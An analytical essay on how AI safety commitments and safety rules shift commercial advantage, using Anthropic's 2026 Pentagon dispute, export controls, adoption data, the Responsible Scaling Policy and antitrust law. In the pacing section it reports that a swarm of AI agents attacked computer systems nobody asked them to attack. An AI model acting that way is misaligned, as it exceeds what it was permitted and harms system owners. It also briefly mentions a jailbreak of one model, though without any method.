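Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for autonomous lethal weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of War, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused on 26 February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit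 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the court's opinion.

A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

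The episode tests a safety policy rather than a piece of research, but it shows unusually clearly what such a policy can cost. Anthropic's statements about the cost differed. On 5 March, its chief executive reassured customers that the "vast majority" were unaffected (Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*). Four days later, the company sued, saying in its complaint that "hundreds of millions of dollars" were at risk in the near term, according to Fortune (2026). Its finance chief told the court that losses could reach $5 billion if the government discouraged companies more broadly from working with Anthropic, and its commercial chief described customers pausing negotiations, demanding escape clauses and cancelling meetings (TechRound).

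These statements are compatible, because the legal restriction was narrow and the fear it caused could spread much further. But each also suited its audience, since a company has reason to stress how little has changed when it wants to keep customers and to stress the damage when it wants urgent help from a court.

Other companies reacted less dramatically. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defence, and the arms maker Lockheed Martin expected little effect because it didn't depend on any one supplier of language models (Fortune). Some defence contractors dropped Claude. Even so, Lightsource reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year in early March, up from about $14 billion weeks earlier. This growth makes a collapse in sales implausible, but it doesn't show how much faster sales might have grown without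 the dispute.

### Downloads and business customers

The public reaction was easier to see. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and on 28 February Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's US store. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower that Claude's US downloads rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day, roughly doubling in two days. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, grew about 9% a day. If Claude's had grown at that rate, it would have had a little over half as many downloads on 28 February.

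That comparison probably overstates the effect, because Claude was already rising fast. It ranked 42nd on 8 February (EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*) and first reached the top ten on 13 February, after Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl (9to5Mac).

ChatGPT uninstalls nearly quadrupled on Saturday 28 February, but daily US users were down only about 2% from a week earlier. The 13% fall from the previous day is a less reliable measure because it compares a Saturday with a Friday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also 60 times the size of Claude's.

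Businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to ARY News' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, so their behaviour matters more than other customers'. Ramp, an American company that manages business spending, counts how many of its customers pay each developer. The table combines three Ramp updates, starting with *Anthropic's breakout month*. OpenAI's share for February and both companies' shares for March are calculated from the monthly changes Ramp reported.

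| Month | Firms paying Anthropic | Change in points | Firms paying OpenAI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | | 36.8% | |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | +2.8 | 35.9% | −0.9 |
| February | 24.4% | +4.9 | 34.4% | −1.5 |
| March | 30.6% | +6.2 | 35.2% | +0.8 |
| April | 34.4% | +3.8 | 32.3% | −2.9 |

Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* argues that performance alone can't explain Anthropic's gain in February. OpenAI's coding tool was about as good as Anthropic's and cheaper, yet Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian suggested that Claude had become "cool", and that the backlash against OpenAI's Pentagon deal had made the contrast between the two companies clearer.

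The backlash doesn't fit the dates very well, because the dispute came to a head in the last days of February, too late to account for much of that month's gain. March is a better test because it was the first full month after OpenAI's deal. Anthropic gained more in March than in any other month, but OpenAI also gained. So there is no sign that businesses left OpenAI in protest, though some new buyers may have chosen Anthropic because of the dispute.

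Whatever Anthropic's advantage was, it didn't protect the company for long. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* already listed outages, usage limits and rising costs as threats. By August, OpenAI was gaining ground again, and Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reported that firms readily switched providers based on performance, price and data restrictions.

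### The June export-control order

The second clash was over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, successors to Claude Mythos Preview. In June, the government barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Lawfare's October account dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026), the company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had apparently reported the technique.

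Anthropic's earlier warnings about Mythos may have made officials more willing to act. If so, the order is an example of how openness can hurt the company, a risk it describes to investors. But the government later imposed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model, which suggests it would have restricted any sufficiently capable model, regardless of what its developer had published.

The effect on sales is just as hard to isolate. Anthropic's revenue grew about 45% in the third quarter, much less than in the second. The order had ended by the first day of the third quarter, though customers who lost a model overnight might have taken their next project elsewhere. Mowshowitz offers other explanations for the slowdown: people disliked some of Anthropic's recent models, Fable had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that such orders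 could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). The harm might have more to do with reliability than with safety, since a business that builds on a model needs to know the model will remain available.

### Does a safety mission license aggression?

Cynics ask why Anthropic released Fable if Mythos was so dangerous, and why it fought a government that was doing what Anthropic seemed to want. Thompson, a technology analyst, thinks commercial pressure explains Anthropic's behaviour quite well. Developers of free models, mostly Chinese, soon copy much of what the leading developers spend billions to build. A developer that can't stay ahead or keep its users may never recover its costs.

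In his view, Anthropic stands out because it uses its belief in its own commitment to safety to justify pursuing its business interests aggressively and even defying the government. Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains the central premise of this justification, that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anyone who accepts this premise can regard each new customer as a gain for safety.

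If Thompson is right, a reputation for safety is valuable partly because of its effect on a company's own employees, who may work harder and accept more ruthless decisions if they think winning protects the world. That would be a competitive advantage even if no customer cared about safety, and surveys of buyers would not measure it.

The usual reply is that Anthropic has made real sacrifices. It lost a government customer over its restrictions on Claude, and it held back Mythos Preview from general sale. It also gave a trust with no financial stake the power to elect most of its board. Mowshowitz still expects the founders to stay in control, because a special share gives them 50.1% of the vote on most other shareholder matters.

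These costs show that the company's commitments sometimes constrain it, but they don't refute Thompson, because a company can accept losses to uphold some of its principles and use the same principles to excuse other decisions. A better test would look at decisions where safety and revenue conflict and few outsiders are watching. For example, it could measure how often managers shorten testing to meet a launch date. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will slow its frontier work only if the rest of the industry does too. Thompson's argument would predict that, but so would Gan's model, in which one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

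### Market surveys, questionnaires and ratings

Market-share surveys show which developers are ahead, but usually not why, and some come from publishers with a stake in the results. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts business spending on AI deployment at $177 billion. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its website congratulates the company on its share offering. The figures may still be right, but an analyst should check who answered the survey, who chose the questions and whether a publisher without a stake finds the same trend.

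Ramp observes payments by more than 85,000 American businesses, so it doesn't depend on people's memories. But Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that Ramp counts a firm as a user if it makes any payment during the month. A firm that spends $20 therefore counts as much as one that spends $2 million, and Ramp's customers may not resemble businesses in general. Ramp's series may also have breaks. Begeek gives May shares of 41% for Anthropic and 39% for OpenAI, both almost 7 points above Ramp's April figures, and equal jumps for two competitors look more like a change in method than a month of growth.

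Procurement questionnaires get closer to the reasons for a purchase, but a bank may ask forty questions about safety and then choose the cheapest supplier that passes. Tenders with published scoring are more useful because they show how the buyer weighs safety against price. Suppose safety counts for 10 points out of 100, one developer scores 9 and another 6, and a price cut of 1% earns one point. The better safety score is then worth as much as a 3% price cut. Safety restrictions can also count against a developer, as they did when the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". That penalty would not show up in a questionnaire that only covers whether a supplier has safety policies.

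Independent ratings, such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, measure what experts think of a developer. Customers may disagree with the rating or never have heard of it. The experts also rely partly on what companies disclose, so a secretive company could get a lower grade than its practices deserve. An analyst can test whether a rating matters commercially by checking whether customers or job applicants respond when a grade changes. If they don't, the rating may still be a useful guide to safety, but it is weak evidence of competitive advantage.

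### Asking buyers to choose

In a choice experiment, buyers pick between invented offers that differ in price, performance and safety. The analyst then finds the scores for each feature that best explain the choices, using the same formula that turns a reward model's scores into probabilities.

Suppose an independent safety audit adds 0.6 to an offer's score, and each $10,000 off the annual price adds 0.2. About 65% of buyers would choose an offer with the audit over an otherwise identical one without it. The audit is worth as much to buyers as a $30,000 discount.

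This measures the value of an audit. To measure the value of a reputation, the analyst can add developers' names to the offers. If one name adds 0.3 compared with a rival's, it is worth $15,000 per contract. Part of that value may come from the developer's coding record or customer service, so to estimate what safety research adds, the analyst can show a random half of the buyers an accurate summary of the developer's research before they choose. If the name is worth 0.35 to this group and 0.3 to the other, the research adds $2,500 per contract among buyers who know about it. That figure needs scaling down, because most real buyers won't have read the summary.

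People spend more freely in an experiment with hypothetical purchases than they do with real money, and they may want to look responsible to the researcher. Large companies also buy through committees, where the lawyer and the engineer may want different things. The experiment should include the people who approve such purchases, and the analyst should check its predictions against the contracts they later sign.

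### An event study with a comparison group

An event study compares what happened after an event with what would probably have happened without it. Suppose Developer A refuses a government contract on safety grounds at the end of month 3. The table shows invented figures for its monthly sales to private companies, in millions of dollars, and the average for a group of developers uninvolved in the dispute.

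| Month | Developer A | Growth | Comparison group | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 50 | |
| 2 | 110 | 10% | 52.5 | 5% |
| 3 | 121 | 10% | 55.1 | 5% |
| 4 (after the refusal) | 140 | 16% | 59.5 | 8% |

A's sales rose by $19 million in month 4, to $140 million, but not all of that increase can be credited to the refusal. A was already growing by 10% a month, which would have taken sales to $133.1 million and left $6.9 million to explain. The whole market also sped up in month 4. Before the refusal, A grew 5 percentage points faster than the comparison group. If that gap had continued, A would have grown by 13%, to $136.7 million. The estimated effect of the refusal is therefore $3.3 million.

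A also lost a contract worth $4 million a month because of the refusal, leaving it $0.7 million a month worse off overall. Its rival B took the contract but lost $2 million a month in private sales to customers who disapproved, for a net gain of $2 million a month. If the only other rival was unaffected, A's rivals gained an average of $1 million a month, and A's relative shift is −$1.7 million a month. For simplicity, these figures count sales as gains and exclude the cost of serving customers.

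B can't be in the comparison group because the dispute changed its sales too. Developers that seem uninvolved can also bias the estimate. If some of B's former customers moved to them, the refusal would have caused part of their 8% growth, and the estimate for A would be too low.

The analyst should repeat the calculation for months in which nothing happened. If it often produces "effects" of $5 million in either direction, the $3.3 million could easily be chance. Following sales for another six months would show whether the new customers stayed. In the Pentagon case, the Super Bowl advertisements came two weeks before the refusal, so an analyst whose study started in mid-February would mistake a surge caused by advertising for A's normal growth.

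Share prices react within minutes, so they allow faster event studies. Suppose a developer's shares usually move 1.5% for every 1% move in the market. If they fall 6% on a day when the market falls 2%, the market accounts for 3 points and the other 3 may reflect that day's news. The method works better for a company that mainly sells AI than for Google, whose other businesses would obscure the effect of most safety news.

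Very few safety papers have effects large enough for either method to detect. For an ordinary grant, an analyst can ask a developer's sales staff whether customers have ever mentioned the research, and ask new recruits whether it influenced their choice of employer. If hardly anyone has heard of the research, the best estimate of the reputational gain is close to zero.

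## Measuring who gains from safety rules and standards

Safety research can change the market even if customers have never heard of it, provided legislators turn it into a rule. Lawmakers usually base technical procedures on something a company already does, which gives that company a head start in complying.

### From one company's policy to law

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does if it finds them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, no AI company had published such a framework before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy sorted models into safety levels,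 an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each higher level required stronger protection against misuse and theft. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the approach.

Other developers and governments built on it over the next two years.

| Text | What it kept | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023) | Tests for dangerous abilities, with stricter safeguards for worse results | Scored four kinds of risk separately, from low to critical |
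| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) | Ability thresholds and regular testing | Set "critical capability levels" for each kind of risk, but left the response more open |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Thresholds, and a promise to stop if safeguards can't keep risk below them | Extended the practice to 16 companies, with a deadline of February 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Frameworks, risk levels and outside evaluation | Offered a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which carries fines, and named risks that every signatory must assess |
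| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Published frameworks | Made large developers publish and follow one by law, and added incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | Most of California's approach | Cut the usual deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, starting in January 2027 |

The duty to stop grew weaker over time. The Seoul companies promised to stop in extreme cases, but each set its own limits and nobody could enforce them. Signatories of the EU code go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. California's law has no such condition. A large developer must follow its own framework, but it decides most of what the framework contains and can change it if it publishes its reasons. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk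 of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced most of the bill with rules like California's.

Anthropic also loosened its promise in February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, when it released version 3.0 of the RSP (Anthropic, 2026). It said the new version would reinforce what had worked and make decisions more transparent. This version relies less on fixed commitments to stop and more on a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. GovAI thought the reports valuable, though they depend largely on the company's own account. It also preferred honesty about constraints to promises the company wouldn't keep.

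Anthropic (2026) still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The policy inspired several laws, but it is now less strict than the version lawmakers started from, and the laws did not prevent the change.

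### Do rivals copy good practice?

Anthropic hopes its practices will spread through what it calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that rivals can adopt published safety techniques and that competition for staff pushes them to match responsible practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which "almost without fail" become much more interested in that practice. He says the effect is stronger if Anthropic leads the industry, but accepts that leading also speeds the industry up.

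OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published one eight months after Anthropic. Competition for recruits could explain those dates, but the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline set by the Seoul commitments, which explains their timing much better than competition for recruits does. Anthropic may still deserve some credit, because the officials who drafted those commitments already had its framework as a working example.

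Cheap practices have also spread further than expensive ones. Most leading Western developers now publish a framework, which costs a large company little. The promise to stop, which could cost billions, has mostly disappeared from American law and from Anthropic's policy. Even the cheap practices are far from universal. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) cites a finding by the consultancy Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release in the year to June 2026.

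Developers can also copy a rival that weakens its safety commitments. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. GovAI worries that other companies will use version 3.0 of the RSP as an excuse to weaken their commitments. A fair test of the race to the top therefore has to count the practices that developers drop after a rival does.

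A tougher test of the claim began on 30 November, when Anthropic delayed its newest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The claim will look stronger if rivals hold back comparable models for similar work, and weaker if they use the time to win Anthropic's customers. An analyst can also test the hiring mechanism directly by asking people who declined a developer's job offer why they did so, then checking whether, within a year, the developer changed the practice they cited.

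### How a firm can profit from a rule that binds it

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, including rules that keep competitors out. When rules come to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain, economists call it regulatory capture. A few firms may each have millions of dollars at stake in a rule, while each member of the public has a few cents, so the firms can organise much more easily. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States where farmers owned more trucks allowed heavier loads, which suggests that farmers had influence. States with better roads also allowed heavier loads, as an impartial engineer would have recommended.

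Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) describes how a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. Suppose a rule adds 10 cents to a leader's cost per unit and $1 to its rivals', and the market price rises by 60 cents. If the leader's sales hold up, it earns 50 cents more on each unit. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the leader to lose money first.

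AI rules could have this effect for several reasons. If lawmakers copied a developer's policy, that developer already has the staff, tests and paperwork to comply. Some compliance costs are about the same for a company of any size, so they burden small companies most. A rule may also measure something that one developer happens to do well or avoid.

Suppose a law requires every developer to write a framework, test its models for catastrophic risks and report incidents, at a fixed cost of $5 million a year.

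| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Cost if the law covers everyone | $5 million (0.05% of revenue) | $5 million (10% of revenue) |
| Cost if the law exempts firms with revenue below $500 million | $5 million (0.05% of revenue) | $0 |

Without the exemption, both developers lose the same amount, so the relative shift in dollars is zero. But the small developer might not survive. If it closed and customers who spend $10 million a year moved to the large developer, a 50% profit margin on those sales would cover the large developer's entire compliance bill. With the exemption, the small developer stays in business and the large one loses $5 million.

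Exemptions create a problem just above the threshold. A developer with revenue of $495 million that wins a $10 million contract becomes subject to the law, and compliance costs half the contract's value. The developer may turn down the contract or sell itself to a larger company.

California's fullest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and New York's amended law uses the same revenue figure. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, whatever its developer earns, though the code allows smaller companies simpler procedures. A start-up with one very large training run could therefore face more duties in Europe than in California. Even where a small developer is exempt, it still has to produce the same documents as larger ones if a customer, such as a bank, demands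 them from every supplier.

### Who should set the pace?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slower race because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Mills reports that some security experts called this forecast far-fetched.

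Amodei's essay proposes three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers more time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

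Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He doubts that an industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the proposed coordination a cartel. He cites two precedents. In 1975, American regulators recognised three credit-rating agencies without publishing criteria for how others could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. The agencies took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985, European carmakers won an exemption from competition law by arguing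 that complex, safety-critical vehicles required them to control who sold and serviced cars.

Gomez also has a stake in this. Cohere sells itself as an alternative to American suppliers, and it reported "huge" new interest when the US government blocked Anthropic's models in June (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*). Cohere also signed the Seoul commitments, so it doesn't object to shared standards as such. His precedents show two separate dangers that an analyst can check for in any proposal: a closed list of approved evaluators and payment by the companies under review.

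Large companies that ask for safety rules faced suspicion before this dispute began. In *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, Harrison (2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance's advice to ask whether such rules benefit the public or the incumbent. Harrison, an investor, notes that companies that sell closed models tend to favour control, whereas Meta, which then gave its models away, favoured openness. This pattern fits self-interest, but it would also arise if people who already worried about misuse chose to build closed models.

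A cartel of AI developers that agreed to slow down would be hard to sustain, because a single well-funded developer that stayed out could take customers from its members. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, observes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join one.

Defenders of the proposals reply that the rules would also bind the companies that sponsor them. Anthropic has accepted outside evaluators and delayed a model, and it told investors that rules it supports could slow its growth relative to competitors. These burdens make a purely cynical explanation less likely. But Salop and Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, so the defence works only if the sponsor's costs are large compared with its rivals'. It works for a six-week delay that only Anthropic bears, but not for a reporting duty that Anthropic already meets.

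### When slowing down together breaks the law

American developers that agreed to slow down could face lawsuits. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, and weigh the benefits of most others against their harms. A joint pause could be one of the most useful safety measures, but it could look like an agreement to restrict output, which antitrust law is meant to prevent.

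The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. It guarantees that courts will weigh the research's benefits, and it limits damages to actual losses instead of triple that amount. However, it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review. Felstead also proposes that developers share computing power for safety work, partly to support smaller ones. Small developers would gain from that only if the large ones let them join.

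In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a narrower exemption. Mills reports that their bill would let AI developers share information about threats, including distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. The sponsors say the ban on price-fixing would remain. As Mills describes it, the exemption covers sharing information about attackers, not agreeing to slow down, so it would not legalise Amodei's second step. It could still shift advantage towards frontier developers, which have the most to lose from distillation, because better defences would make it harder for followers to catch up cheaply.

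*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and suggests ways to structure safety talks in the meantime. The companies can answer that their legal fears are real, because in September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need a waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Even a weak case is expensive to defend, and small developers would find the legal fees harder to pay.

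### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared confidentially with a few congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

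Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds Anthropic's draft bill much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Evaluators would certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Hashim prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures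 and automated AI research.

Gomez's rating-agency precedent only partly fits this draft, because developers would pay their own evaluators but almost anyone could become one. Open entry prevents a small group of evaluators from shutting out competitors, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

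Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that congressional offices had wanted to know how Anthropic's published proposals might look as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He said the damage thresholds came directly from California law, and that courts should guard against abuse of the power to stop a model because that power is substantial. He also said the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers, and left federal export controls in place. He promised to revise the section on state laws and accepted that the thresholds probably needed another look. Amodei later said that he hadn't read the text and that the team had exceeded its task, according to EconoTimes'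 *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

Mowshowitz replied that the government should be able to withdraw a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters can't be undone. In his view, Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes a backlash broad enough to put the company on the defensive.

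To estimate who would gain from the limits on blocking, an analyst can multiply each developer's chance of being blocked by the cost of a block. Suppose a block would cost any developer $500 million. If Anthropic faces a 20% chance of one each year and two rivals face 5% each, complete protection is worth $100 million a year to Anthropic and $25 million to each rival, so Anthropic gains $75 million a year more than each of them. But the draft bill kept export controls, which the government used against Anthropic in June, so its actual protection would be worth much less. The analyst should count only the kinds of block that the bill would prevent.

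### A limit on perplexity

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. At the end of the month, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

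Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or piece of a word, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N pieces that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the words better.

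Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and improves fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power for pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

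The objections are reasonable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could also deliberately flatten its model's probabilities, which raises perplexity without changing the model's most likely answer. The limit would therefore restrain developers that depend on pretraining more than it would restrain those that excel at reinforcement learning. Outsiders don't know which companies those are, so they can't tell whether OpenAI's proposal or Anthropic's objections serve the company that made them. An analyst with access to private figures could work out when each developer would reach the limit under perplexity and under two or three other measures. If one measure consistently gives a developer an extra year before it reaches the limit, that developer's support for the measure deserves scrutiny.

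The form of a limit matters as much as the metric. Suppose a leader scores 100 on some scale and a follower 90. If both may advance by only 10 points a year, the leader can stay 10 points ahead. If both must stop at 105 until they have better safeguards, the follower can catch up. A limit on the rate of progress therefore tends to protect the leader, while a ceiling tends to help followers unless the leader is the first to have the safeguards.

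### Comparing laws, lobbying and costs

To measure who gains from a rule, an analyst can start by splitting the legal text into separate duties and recording which developers already met each one, since when and how strictly. The comparison should use the policies in force before drafting began, because developers rewrite them once they see a law coming. If all the leading developers already met a duty, none of them gains much on the others, but if only one did, it has a head start.

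The next step is to log each requested change, everyone who requested it, whether the next draft adopted it and whom it helped. For California's SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, the log would include Anthropic's July 2024 request that legislators drop a proposed new regulator and rely less on penalties before any harm had occurred. The amended bill removed the regulator and narrowed those penalties, though Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Many other companies also wanted a weaker bill, so researchers can't credit Anthropic with every change. The EU code is easier to study because its drafters published three versions before the final one.

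A log of public submissions misses private lobbying. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would not have appeared in one until Politico obtained it. Lobbying disclosures and officials' calendars can reveal some of it, and legislative staff may be willing to say whose wording they started from.

Finally, the analyst estimates what each developer has to spend because of the rule, excluding work it would have done anyway. In this invented example, meeting the rule costs $5 million a year, the sponsor already spends $4 million of that voluntarily, and the start-up is exempt.

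| Developer | Revenue | Added cost | Share of revenue | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | $10 billion | $1 million | 0.01% | +$1.5 million |
| Rival | $1 billion | $5 million | 0.5% | −$4.5 million |
| Start-up | $50 million | $0 | 0% | +$3 million |

The rule costs the sponsor money, but the sponsor still gains relative to the average of its competitors. The start-up gains twice as much, and the medium-sized rival loses most. An analyst who compared only the largest and smallest companies would miss the rival's loss.

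Companies are a poor source for compliance costs, because those that oppose a rule have reason to exaggerate the costs and those that support it have reason to understate them. Invoices from evaluators and job advertisements for compliance staff are more reliable. Analysts should repeat the estimate after a year or two, because companies usually find cheaper ways to comply. The estimate should also include fees that a developer pays to meet its customers' demands rather than legal requirements.

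### Why similar wording is weak evidence of capture

Software can quickly measure how much of a law's wording matches a company's policy, but a close match can have innocent explanations. Both texts may draw on the same sources. Anthropic's policy, for example, drew on METR's ideas and on biosafety rules, so a law that resembles it may be based more on those sources than on the company's work. Lawmakers also have good reason to copy a procedure that someone has already tried.

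Developers can also copy from laws. A program that compared SB 53 with Anthropic's draft bill would find the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people in both, but Anthropic took those figures from SB 53, which California had passed a year earlier.

A captured law may not resemble any company's policy, because lobbyists who persuade a legislature to delete a duty leave no shared wording behind. New York dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models from its law, and that change matters far more to developers than any wording the law shares with their policies.

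To establish capture, an analyst has to show that a developer influenced the rule and that the rule serves the developer at the public's expense. The most convincing case would be a change that only one developer requested, that independent experts opposed, and that raised costs for that developer's rivals without reducing risk. If the change also made the public safer, the developer's gain may be justified. The analyst should then record the gain as a relative shift and look for a design, such as a size threshold or an open list of evaluators, that would keep the safety benefit and reduce the shift.

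## Estimating the effect of a grant and choosing its terms

A single grant can shift advantage through several channels. A project that builds a test also trains the people who build it, and legislators may later write the test into law. To add up such different effects, an analyst needs a common unit. The most practical one is replacement cost, meaning what a developer would have had to spend to get the same benefit itself, because analysts can look up salaries, computing prices and consultants' fees but can rarely find out how much profit a safeguard earns.

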